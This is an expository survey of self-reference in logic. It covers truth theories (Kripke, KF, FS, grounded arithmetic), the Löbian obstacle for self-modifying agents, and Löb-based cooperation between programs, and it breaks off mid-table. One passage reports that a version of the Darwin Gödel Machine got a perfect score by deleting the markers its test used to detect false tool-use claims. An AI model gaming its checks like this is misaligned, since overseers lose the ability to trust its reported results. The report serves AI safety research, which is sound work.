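A bug in HOL Light could also have let through a false proof of HOL Light's correctness. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in just this proof. The proof assistant Isabelle, which works quite differently inside, can recheck HOL Light's proofs.

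His model left out the rules for introducing definitions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added these rules in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016) and produced a verified implementation.

The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a more complex logic. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes a project that uses Coq itself to specify this logic and verify a realistic proof checker for it. In Coq, a proof is a program and the statement it proves is the program's type, so checking a proof means checking that the program has that type.

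*Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes that MetaCoq's verified checker assumes normalisation, the property that every program in the logic reaches a final form when run. A proof of a contradiction would be a program with no final form, so normalisation implies that the logic is consistent. Therefore, if Rocq is consistent, it can't prove normalisation for its own full logic. It can prove normalisation for weaker logics, and an earlier project used it to do so for a logic without inductive types, such as the type of natural numbers. *Lean4Lean* (2024) is a similar project to verify a checker for the proof assistant Lean, using Lean itself.

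## Languages that contain their own truth predicate

The predicate True in CT applies only to sentences that don't contain it. We can add a second predicate for the sentences that contain the first, then a third, and so on, which gives Tarski's hierarchy of languages. But English has a single word "true", and we often apply it to statements that contain the word.

Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) gives an example from Watergate. Suppose John Dean says that all of Richard Nixon's statements about Watergate are false, and Nixon says the same about Dean's. In a hierarchy of languages, each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other. But we can often work out who is right. If Dean has made some other true statement about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's claim is true.

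For a language with one truth predicate for all its sentences, the liar argument rests on three assumptions: some sentence L is equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝), the T-biconditional True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L holds, and the logical rules lead from L ↔ ¬L to a contradiction. In classical arithmetic the diagonal lemma provides L, so to avoid the contradiction we have to restrict the T-biconditionals or change the logic.

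### Kripke's construction

Kripke allows True to be undefined for some sentences. At stage 0 it is undefined for all of them, and we evaluate as many sentences as we can without it. At stage 1, True holds of the sentences that were true at stage 0, fails for those that were false, and remains undefined for the rest. We then evaluate all sentences again, and so on. The rules come from Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic:

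- ¬φ is true if φ is false, and false if φ is true.
- φ ∨ ψ is true if at least one of the two is true, even if the other is undefined. It is false if both are false.
- ∀xφ(x) is true if φ(n) is true for every n, and false if φ(n) is false for at least one n.

In all other cases the result is undefined. The truth-teller in the last row below is the sentence "This sentence is true".

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | All later stages |
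|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | true | true | true | true |
| "2 + 2 = 4" is true | undefined | true | true | true |
| "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" is true | undefined | undefined | true | true |
| the liar | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| the truth-teller | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The liar sentence L can get a value at some stage only if True(⌜L⌝) has one, and True(⌜L⌝) has a value only if L got one at an earlier stage. So there is no first stage at which L gets a value. The same reasoning applies to the truth-teller.

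Stage ω combines the results of all the finite stages. Each finite stage covers only part of the series "2 + 2 = 4", "'2 + 2 = 4' is true", and so on, so the sentence "Every sentence in that series is true" first gets a value at stage ω. We then continue through larger ordinals.

Once a sentence has a value, it keeps it, because defining True for more sentences never changes a value that Kleene's rules have already produced. Eventually no more sentences get a value, since otherwise we would run out of sentences. Kripke notes that for arithmetic, the process stops at the first ordinal that has no computable description. The result is a fixed point, in which every sentence φ has the same value as True(⌜φ⌝), or neither has a value.

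The statements by Dean and Nixon get truth values in this process if the facts are favourable, and nobody has to assign them levels in advance. If the facts are unfavourable, the statements can be undefined. Kripke thinks that any adequate theory must allow for this, because the wording of such statements doesn't show whether they lead to a paradox.

The truth-teller and the liar behave differently if we assign them a truth value at the start. If True holds of the truth-teller at stage 0, the truth-teller is true, so True still holds of it at stage 1. This leads to a different fixed point, in which the truth-teller is true, and there is another in which it is false. If True holds of the liar at stage 0, the liar is false, so we would have to reverse our choice at stage 1. No fixed point gives the liar a truth value, and Kripke calls sentences with this property paradoxical.

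"Either this sentence or its negation is true" is a third case. It has no value in the smallest fixed point and is true in some other fixed points, but it isn't false in any. If it were false, its negation would be true, which would make the sentence itself true.

### What the fixed point cannot express

In the fixed point, L ∨ ¬L is undefined, so the law of excluded middle fails. Kripke also considers a rule that makes a sentence true if it is classically true however we fill the gaps in True. Under this rule, L ∨ ¬L is true, though neither L nor ¬L is.

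The liar isn't true in the fixed point, but the language can't express this. The obvious candidate, ¬True(⌜L⌝), is equivalent to L and therefore undefined. Even the statement that the liar has no value is made in set theory, where we carried out the construction. Kripke concedes that this may be a weakness and writes that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us".

Kripke suggests that fixed points describe natural language before people reflect on how "true" gets its meaning, and that concepts such as "paradoxical" appear only once philosophers do so. This is plausible for "paradoxical", but less so for "not true", an ordinary phrase that people readily apply to the liar sentence.

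We can make ¬True(⌜L⌝) true by "closing off" the fixed point, so that True is false of every sentence it didn't already hold of. But then L is true as well, while True(⌜L⌝) is false. True still defines truth for the language before we closed it off, but we need another predicate to define truth for the closed-off language.

*Modes of Truth* (Nicolai and Stern 2021) compares other interpretations of Kleene's third value. Paraconsistent theories count the liar as both true and false, and reject the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. Other theories keep every classical inference but don't always let us chain them. In these theories, the liar sentence L has value ½, and an inference is valid if its conclusion has value ½ or 1 whenever its premises all have value 1. L then follows from 2 + 2 = 4, because L never has value 0, and 0 = 1 follows from L, because L never has value 1.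 But 0 = 1 doesn't follow from 2 + 2 = 4.

### KF: Kripke's truth in classical logic

KF, the Kripke–Feferman theory, describes Kripke's fixed points in classical logic. It consists of PA, with induction for formulas that contain True, and axioms such as these:

- ¬¬φ is true exactly when φ is true.
- φ ∨ ψ is true exactly when φ or ψ is true, and ¬(φ ∨ ψ) is true exactly when ¬φ and ¬ψ are both true.
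- "φ is true" is true exactly when φ is true, and "φ is not true" is true exactly when ¬φ is true.
- No sentence is true together with its negation. (Some versions of KF leave this out.)

KF doesn't have Tarski's clause "¬φ is true exactly when φ isn't", because for some φ neither φ nor ¬φ is true in a fixed point. Horsten, Leigh and Leitgeb report in *Revision Revisited* (2012) that every model of KF whose domain is the ordinary natural numbers is one of Kripke's fixed points.

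KF can prove the liar sentence:

1. Suppose L is true. L is the sentence "L is not true", so by the third axiom ¬L is true.
2. L and ¬L are then both true, which contradicts the last axiom. So L isn't true.
3. This is what L states, so KF proves L.

KF therefore proves both L and "L is not true". Like any classical theory, it proves L ∨ ¬L, but it also proves that this disjunction isn't true, because neither L nor ¬L is true. Adding the rule that infers "φ is true" from φ would make KF inconsistent.

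This makes sense if KF describes a closed-off fixed point from outside. The predicate True then means "true in the fixed point", and the theorems of KF can hold without being true in that sense. But then True doesn't express the concept we use when we accept KF and call its theorems true.

### FS: classical truth without a standard model

Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard proposed a theory in 1987, now known as FS, that avoids this mismatch. FS applies Tarski's clauses to all sentences, including those that contain True. Exactly one of φ and ¬φ is therefore always true, even when φ is the liar. In place of the T-biconditionals, FS has two rules:

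- If FS proves φ, it also proves True(⌜φ⌝).
- If FS proves True(⌜φ⌝), it also proves φ.

The rules apply only to theorems, so we can't derive the liar paradox by applying them to an assumption. If FS proved the liar sentence L, it would also prove True(⌜L⌝), which contradicts L. If it proved ¬L, it would prove True(⌜L⌝) and hence L. So if FS is consistent, it proves neither L nor ¬L.

The consistency proof for FS starts by interpreting True as any set of sentences, such as the empty set. Each revision reinterprets True as the set of sentences that were true under the previous interpretation. The liar changes its truth value at each revision. A proof in FS uses the two rules only finitely often, so everything it proves is true after enough revisions. No contradiction is true under any of these interpretations, so FS doesn't prove one.

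But no single interpretation of True on the ordinary numbers makes all the theorems of FS true. Vann McGee proved in 1985 that a broad family of truth theories is ω-inconsistent, and FS belongs to this family. His proof applies the liar paradox to a series of sentences. Let M₀ be a sentence, M₁ the sentence "M₀ is true", M₂ the sentence "M₁ is true", and so on. The diagonal lemma lets us choose M₀ to be equivalent to "some sentence in this series isn't true".

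1. Suppose M₀ is false. Then every sentence in the series is true, including M₀ itself.
2. In particular, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on are true. They state that M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on are true, so by the clause for "for all", the sentence "every sentence in the series is true" is true.
3. FS proves that this sentence implies ¬M₀, so ¬M₀ is true. But M₀ is also true by step 1, which is a contradiction. FS therefore proves M₀.
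4. By its first rule, FS also proves "M₀ is true", "M₁ is true", "M₂ is true" and so on.

So FS proves that each sentence in the series is true, but also that at least one of them isn't. In *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, Stern (2017) derives McGee's result from Löb's theorem and concludes that we can see it as a variant of the second incompleteness theorem.

The arithmetical sentences that FS proves are still all true. Halbach showed in 1994 that they are the same ones proved by the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy. (KF proves more, since it matches a hierarchy that continues far beyond the finite levels.) But people who accept FS can't also accept uniform reflection for it. FS proves that every step-4 sentence is provable in FS, so reflection would imply that they are all true, which FS refutes.

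### Truth as computation

Giving up excluded middle isn't enough to avoid paradoxes. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then 0 = 1". C has the same form as the Santa Claus sentence behind Löb's theorem, and the same reasoning, which starts by assuming that C is true, leads to 0 = 1. This reasoning never uses excluded middle, so it is also valid in intuitionistic logic, which mathematicians use when they accept "φ or ψ" only if they can establish one of the two.

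In *Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction*, Ford (2024) requires us to prove that φ is either true or false before we assume φ to refute it or to prove φ → ψ. Ford calls this requirement *habeas quid*, "you must have a thing in order to use it". His system accepts L ≡ ¬L as a definition, but to prove that L is either true or false, we would first have to prove the same of ¬L, which would again require proving it of L.

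We can think of these sentences as programs that return "true" or "false", and of the liar as a program that calls itself forever. In *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL*, Srikanth and Ford (2026) prove that the truth-teller, the liar and C never return a value. Suppose that the liar, L, returned a value after some number of steps. It would have to evaluate ¬L in fewer steps, and so L in fewer still. There would then be no smallest number of steps in which L returns a value, which is impossible, so L never returns one.

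Reflective Grounded Arithmetic (RGA) extends this approach to quantifiers. In *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026), ∀xφ(x) is true if RGA's proof search finds a proof of φ(x) for an unspecified x, and false if RGA refutes φ(n) for a particular n. **RGA drops excluded middle for statements with quantifiers**, though it still lets us infer φ from ¬¬φ.

In *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (August 2026), Ford announced that RGA can define a truth predicate for its whole language, including sentences with quantifiers. A program within RGA evaluates the coded sentences. Ford proves that the predicate is "adequate" in both directions, meaning that it holds of a sentence's code exactly when the sentence is true in RGA's sense. Whenever RGA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is true.

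RGA still doesn't prove every T-biconditional. Neither L nor "L is true" has a truth value, so "L is true if and only if L" has none either, and RGA doesn't prove it.

RGA also has a much narrower concept of truth than ordinary arithmetic. A sentence is true in RGA's sense exactly when RGA proves it, so an algorithm can list all the true sentences. Tarski's theorem allows a theory to define such a set, and PA defines the set of its own theorems with Prov. RGA differs from PA in having no truths beyond its theorems.

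For example, no algorithm can list all the programs that run forever. So for some program that never stops, RGA can prove for each n that the program is still running after n steps, but "the program never stops" isn't true in RGA. It isn't false either, because there is no n at which the program stops. Most mathematicians would say that this sentence is simply true.

Ford (2026), in *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic*, adds a rule that gives definite answers to many more questions of this kind. In this system, the Gödel sentence has a value even though the system neither proves nor refutes it, and no algorithm can list all the truths any more. So the gap between truth and proof returns when more general statements have definite answers.

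The proof assistant Isabelle has checked Ford's proofs about RGA, including a proof that RGA is consistent. These proofs use Isabelle's classical higher-order logic, so they don't show that RGA can prove its own consistency. In the March slides *Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic*, Ford (2026) asks whether grounded arithmetic could prove its own consistency and how its strength compares with PA's. The usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem fails for grounded arithmetic because the diagonal lemma also needs a *habeas quid* condition. The truth-predicate paper is still a preprint. The computer check shows only that the theorems follow from the definitions, and other logicians still have to examine whether those definitions capture what Ford intends.

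### Truth only for meaningful sentences

*Truth and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) argues that it was a mistake to demand a T-biconditional for every sentence, because a meaningless sentence has a meaningless T-biconditional. Once "true" applies to sentences that contain the word, correct grammar no longer guarantees that a sentence is meaningful.

Restricting the T-biconditionals in this way doesn't let us keep classical logic. Suppose a function assigned "true" or "false" to every meaningful sentence, and consider the sentence "The function assigns 'false' to this sentence". Weaver holds that this sentence would clearly be meaningful, but assigning it either value leads to a contradiction. He concludes that we can't assume every meaningful sentence has a definite truth value, so we have to reason intuitionistically.

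Weaver also needs a concept of *assertibility*, where a sentence is assertible if we are rationally compelled to affirm it. He accepts that every meaningful sentence φ implies "φ is assertible", because on his constructivist view a statement can't be true until we have axioms that prove it. But he rejects the converse, that "φ is assertible" implies φ, even when φ is 0 = 1. His reason is that we keep adopting stronger axioms, and nothing outside them guarantees that they will always be consistent. If we assumed that no falsehood is assertible, the sentence "If this sentence is assertible, then 0 = 1" would let us prove 0 = 1.

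This is similar to Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent theory can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Weaver reports that PA with his axioms for assertibility is consistent and proves that its own consistency is assertible. This is weaker than proving its consistency, because he doesn't allow us to infer φ from "φ is assertible" in general.

The liar can't be meaningless. If it were, it would definitely not be true, so "the liar is not true", which is the liar itself, would have a definite meaning. But if the liar is meaningful, its T-biconditional is assertible, and therefore so is 0 = 1. Weaver doesn't infer 0 = 1 from its assertibility, so he can't conclude that the liar isn't meaningful. He calls the claim that it is meaningful *anomalous*, and admits that this comes "awfully close to being a contradiction".

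Weaver thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the liar sentence is true until we know whether it is meaningful. This avoids the paradox, but only for people who accept that there could be a rationally compelling proof of 0 = 1. Many would see that as a reason to doubt his concept of rational compulsion.

### Why something remains unsayable

Kripke's difficulty with "not true" is an example of a general problem that philosophers call the liar's *revenge*. Suppose a language has a predicate N that is true of exactly the sentences that aren't true, whether they are false or have no value. Let R be the sentence N(⌜R⌝). Then R is true exactly when it isn't true. **So no language that can form R has such a predicate.** Changing the language's logic doesn't avoid this result, as long as we reason classically about the language.

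In his slides, Ford sets aside a strong "not true" for now, but suggests that provability might express it, in which case "L is not true" would mean that L isn't provable. But a sentence P can be defined as "RGA doesn't prove P". RGA is sound, so it can't prove P. P is therefore not true in RGA's sense, but RGA can't prove this, because "RGA doesn't prove P" is P itself.

We can avoid the argument by refusing to assume that R is either true or not true, even when we discuss the language from outside. Weaver does this by using intuitionistic logic throughout. But then we can't classify the liar at all, whereas Kripke can classify it in set theory.

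| Approach | What it keeps | What it loses | What the liar becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke's fixed points | φ and "φ is true" always have the same status | excluded middle | neither true nor false |
| Paraconsistent theories | excluded middle | the rule that a contradiction implies everything | both true and false |
| Non-transitive theories | every classical inference | the right to chain inferences together | valid, like its negation |
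| KF | classical logic and Kripke's rules for "true" | the truth of some of its own theorems | provable, and provably not true |
| FS | classical logic and Tarski's clauses for all sentences | a model with only the ordinary numbers | undecided |
| RGA | unrestricted recursive definitions, and a truth predicate it can define | excluded middle, and a truth value for some ordinary generalisations | a computation that never ends |
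| Weaver's theory | T-biconditionals for meaningful sentences | excluded middle, and the inference from "assertible" to "so" | a sentence whose meaningfulness is anomalous |

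## Agents that act only on proofs

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what Löb's theorem means for machines that build or rewrite other machines. They considered an idealised agent with unlimited time and memory, a theory T, a goal G and a list of possible actions. The agent performs an action only after it has proved in T that the action leads to G. T contains PA and some true axioms about the agent's surroundings, so any action that passes this test does lead to G.

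### The Löbian obstacle

One possible action is to build a successor that has the same goal and also acts only on proofs in T. The successor might be faster or work somewhere the agent can't observe. Before building it, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will lead to G.

The agent could try to work out each of the successor's actions in advance and check them one by one. But then it would have to do all of the successor's work itself, and it can't do this at all if the successor will respond to information that isn't available yet. A general argument would avoid the problem:

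1. The successor performs an action b only if T proves "if the successor performs b, then G".
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So if the successor performs b, then G.

T can prove step 1 from the successor's design. Step 2 is soundness reflection. By Löb's theorem, T can prove soundness reflection only for sentences it proves anyway. The agent can therefore use step 2 only for actions it has already checked. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

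Suppose an agent has to make sure that a printer never prints a false sentence of arithmetic. The agent prints a sentence only after proving it in PA. Someone offers to replace the printer with a faster machine that prints all the theorems of PA. This would be safe, because PA is sound. But to approve the replacement, the agent would have to prove in PA that the new machine will never print 0 = 1, which is equivalent to proving Con(PA).

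The new machine follows the same rule as the agent, so the agent can't approve its own future behaviour either. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine about to rewrite its own code has this problem before it looks at the new code, because it can't affirm the soundness of its present reasoning. The paper also notes that delegating to another agent is harder than accepting its judgement about one particular action, because the delegating agent has to affirm every judgement the other might make.

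The obstacle also affects theories of knowledge and belief. Standard logics of knowledge have the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ", and standard logics of belief have the weaker axiom that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that both kinds of logic become inconsistent if we add self-referring sentences, because knowledge and belief in these logics satisfy counterparts of D1, D2 and D3. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem.

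### Reasoning about a more capable successor

In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Soares named the kind of reasoning the agent needs. *Vingean reflection* is an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be so much more intelligent that it can't predict exactly what they will do. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't foresee in detail what much more intelligent minds would do.

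Such reasoning is often possible in practice. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it chose its moves, which gave them good reason to expect it to win. The Löbian obstacle arises when we require this kind of confidence to take the form of a proof in the same theory that the successor uses.

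Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use the term *tiling agents* for agents that approve successors like themselves, because the same design repeats like tiles. More generally, *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with this research, says that a set of properties "tiles" if agents that have these properties, and whose successors do too, are guaranteed not to change them through self-modification.

### Successors with weaker theories

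PA can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger theory can prove that PA is sound. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₅ can prove that all theorems of T₄ are true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₄. That successor can approve one that uses T₃, and so on. After five steps, the agent uses PA and can't approve another successor.

Each agent is also weaker than the one before. For example, an agent that uses T₁ can rely on Goodstein's theorem when choosing an action, but its successor, which uses PA, can't.

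Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the end. We can also extend the sequence of theories through the infinite ordinals and start there, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

### A chain of theories that never ends

According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's theory falls below a fixed strength. One uses a true statement that the agents' theories can't prove. The following version works when G is a Π1 sentence, such as "at no step does the reactor overheat" for a reactor whose behaviour a program can calculate.

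For a Π1 goal G, the agent only needs to know that the successor's theory is consistent. "If the successor performs b, then G" is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, because G is Π1 and "the successor performs b" is Σ1. If the successor's theory proved a false Π1 sentence, it would also refute that sentence by calculation, so it would be inconsistent.

Let ψ(n) be the statement "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". The theory Tₙ now consists of PA and one more axiom:

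"If ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent."

The diagonal lemma lets us define all these theories at once, although each one refers to the next. If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and each Tₙ can prove its own ψ(n) by calculation. Each theory therefore proves that the next one is consistent. All of them contain PA, so the agents' theories never become weaker than PA.

It remains to show that the theories are consistent:

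1. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), so this theory has a model M. In M, ψ(n) is true for every ordinary n but false from some nonstandard number c onwards.
2. The extra axiom of T_c is true in M, because its condition is false. ZFC proves that theories with true axioms are consistent, so "T_c is consistent" is true in M.
3. It follows that the extra axiom of the theory before T_c is true in M, so that theory is consistent in M too. By induction inside M, the same holds for every earlier theory, including all those with an ordinary number.
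4. For each ordinary n, the natural numbers of M are therefore a model of Tₙ, so Tₙ really is consistent.

Since every Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axiom of Tₙ is true in ℕ, so the theories are also sound.

However, the construction fails if the agents learn that ZFC is consistent. Suppose we add Con(ZFC) to every Tₙ. PA then proves that every Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁. Let A be the sentence "all of these theories are inconsistent". If PA proves A, then each Tₙ proves both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it is inconsistent. Every Tₙ is then inconsistent, so A is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A, and since PA is sound, all the theories are inconsistent.

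So the agents can keep approving successors only while they are ignorant of a fact unrelated to their task. This shows that an endless chain is possible, but such ignorance is a strange reason for an agent to trust its successor.

### The procrastination paradox

The restriction to Π1 goals is essential. Suppose someone has to press a button, but it doesn't matter when. There is one agent for each day, starting with agent 0. Agent n uses a theory Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it. Suppose also that each Tₙ can prove that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

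Agent 0 reasons as follows:

1. Agent 1 either presses the button or leaves it to a later agent.
2. If agent 1 leaves it, then T₁ proves that some agent after agent 1 will press it. Whatever T₁ proves is true, so some agent after agent 1 will press it.
3. In both cases, some agent after agent 0 presses the button.

Agent 0 therefore does not press the button. Each later agent reasons the same way about its successor, so no agent ever presses it. Yudkowsky described this *procrastination paradox* in 2013.

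Every Tₙ proves the false statement that a later agent will press the button. By the same argument, if an algorithm can produce an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the soundness of the next, none of them is sound. They can still be consistent. For each particular agent, T₀ proves that the agent doesn't press the button, because that agent's theory proves that a later agent will. But T₀ also proves that some agent presses it, so T₀ is ω-inconsistent, like the truth theory FS.

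The chain that proves only consistency avoids the paradox because "some later agent presses the button" isn't a Π1 sentence, so an agent in that chain can't infer it from the fact that its successor has proved it.

### Trust that runs out

With a deadline on day 100, the paradox disappears because the agent for that day can't leave the button to anyone else. A method called *parametric polymorphism* uses a similar idea without choosing a particular deadline. All agents use the same theory P, which adds a constant κ to PA. The constant stands for some natural number, but P has no axiom about which one. For every formula φ(x), P has the axiom:

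"If κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)."

So an agent can trust what its successor proves about κ, but only after lowering κ by one. If κ is 0, the axioms don't allow any trust. We can prove by induction that the axioms are true whichever natural number κ stands for. They are trivially true for 0. If they are true for n, then everything P proves is true for n, which is what the axioms require for n + 1.

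Suppose now that each agent acts only after proving in P that no accident will occur in the next κ steps. It can approve a successor with the same rule:

1. The agent checks that no accident will occur in the current step.
2. The successor will act only after proving in P that no accident will occur in the κ steps after it takes over.
3. If κ > 0, the axiom implies that no accident will occur in the first κ − 1 of those steps. Together with the current step, this makes κ steps. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

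The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, with no loss of strength. A comment in the discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* confirms that such agents can always tile and that the theory can prove this. Since P is sound for every value of κ, no accident will occur. Agents that use P also can't put off pressing the button forever, because P would then have proved something false.

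The disadvantage is that the goal has to mention κ. If the goal is G alone, the agent can only prove "if κ > 0, then the successor's actions lead to G". This isn't enough, because P doesn't prove κ > 0.

Neither construction covers agents that must deal with uncertainty. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, explains that the method depends on logic being monotonic, meaning that a proof remains valid when we learn more. A probability estimate can change with new evidence, so an agent may have reason to reject a successor's estimate even if the successor calculated it correctly. Agents with limited computing power present another problem, because they can't find the best possible action, and accepting any action that is good enough is too weak a standard.

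*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would tile.

### Would a real machine need such proofs?

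*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. An agent that proves things about its environment must assume how likely different environments are and how reliable its own memory is. These assumptions are arbitrary, so the proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Proofs in pure mathematics don't have this problem because they don't depend on observations.

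According to the announcement of the draft, a realistic AI would work very differently, but proofs have an advantage when a machine modifies itself many times. If each modification passes every test but has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 modifications is about 63%. Proofs don't add a new risk at each step, because they are all reliable if their axioms are true. A computer chip is also predictable enough for the axioms to describe it accurately.

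This is a good argument for proving that a modification preserves some precisely defined property of the code. It doesn't help much with the claim that the new code will achieve a goal in the outside world, where the axioms are uncertain too. If an axiom is false, the conclusions of all the proofs that use it can be false at once.

A commenter on the announcement also objected that there are perhaps 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of future AI, so work on any one of them will probably turn out to be irrelevant. In the commenter's view, we could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions.

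The announcement defends the research with an analogy to chess. It says that knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, but that someone who doesn't even know how to do that is confused about the game and has no hope of building a good chess program. A reply in the discussion adds that the formal model lets researchers say exactly what goes wrong when probabilities replace proofs. These are reasonable defences, but they don't show that a real machine would face the Löbian obstacle, since it may never require a proof before it acts.

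### Gödel machines with and without proofs

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite its own code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its goal and known facts about its environment. While one part of the program works on its tasks, another part searches for a proof that some rewrite would lead to higher expected utility than continuing the search. The program carries out the rewrite as soon as it finds such a proof. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof search.

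Schmidhuber argued that such a rewrite is the best choice available according to the axioms, because the alternative was to continue the search, which might have found a better one. But if the new version will also rewrite itself based on proofs, it may be hard to show that the rewrite is an improvement without trusting those future proofs, which leads back to the Löbian obstacle. A rewrite that only replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one doesn't require such trust. The announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also calls Schmidhuber's rule for accepting a rewrite underspecified.

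The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces proofs with tests. It starts with a program that uses a fixed language model to write code:

1. Choose a program from an archive, which at first contains only the original.
2. Let the program change its own code.
3. Test the new version on programming problems.
4. If it can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it isn't the best version so far.

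After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On a second set, Polyglot, it went from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system doesn't need a theory of its own soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't limit it.

Tests have a different weakness, because a program can pass them without having the property they are supposed to measure. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the programs from claiming to have used tools they hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect false claims. A proof about the code could have ruled out that change, but only if someone had first defined precisely what the programs must not do.

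### How Löb's theorem helps two programs cooperate

Löb's theorem can also make agreement between programs possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one common version, each receives 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and receive 0.

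The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, first considers CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and no program can gain by defecting against CliqueBot. But CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it only in formatting.

FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. Since PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Bárász and colleagues showed in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first.

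Let a be the sentence "A cooperates with B" and b the sentence "B cooperates with A", where A and B are FairBots whose code may differ. As before, □ means "PA proves".

1. By the definition of the programs, PA proves a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a.
2. If PA proves a ∧ b, it proves both a and b. By line 1, both programs then cooperate. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a ∧ b.

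Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. If A and B are the same program, then a is equivalent to □a, so it is a Henkin sentence.

The same reasoning can lead to defection. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects will defect against a copy of itself, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. When the two copies meet, "it defects" is equivalent to "PA proves that it defects". So "it defects" is again a Henkin sentence, PA proves it, and both copies defect.

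FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could gain more by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. If the opponent is FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA, so PrudentBot uses PA + Con(PA) for this check.

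Programs can also cooperate without proofs by running each other's code. To avoid running each other forever, a program can sometimes act without running its opponent first. Levine notes that supporters of this method consider it more robust than the argument from Löb's theorem.

### Limiting the length of proofs

FairBot isn't a realistic program, because its search never ends if there is no proof. In 2019, Andrew Critch therefore studied a version that searches only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this version DupocBot(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

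Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof with at most k symbols". Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a formula φ(k): **if the theory proves that □ₖφ(k) implies φ(k) for all k above some number, then φ(k) has a proof with at most k symbols for all large enough k.**

Let φ(k) be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If φ(k) has a proof with at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so φ(k) is true. The theory can prove this implication for every k. By Critch's theorem, φ(k) then has a proof with at most k symbols whenever k is large enough, so the two copies cooperate.

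This proof doesn't go through the search step by step, which would take far more than k symbols. Instead, it shows what the search must find. But it still has to refer to k, and the numeral for k that we have used so far, 0 with k S's in front, already has more than k symbols. The theory therefore needs shorter names for numbers, and also reasonably short proofs that other proofs are correct. Critch assumed that the theory has these features, whereas Duclaux and colleagues specify a theory S and prove what they need:

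| What Critch assumed | What happens in S |
|---|---|
| The theory can express every computable function. | This holds because S contains PA. |
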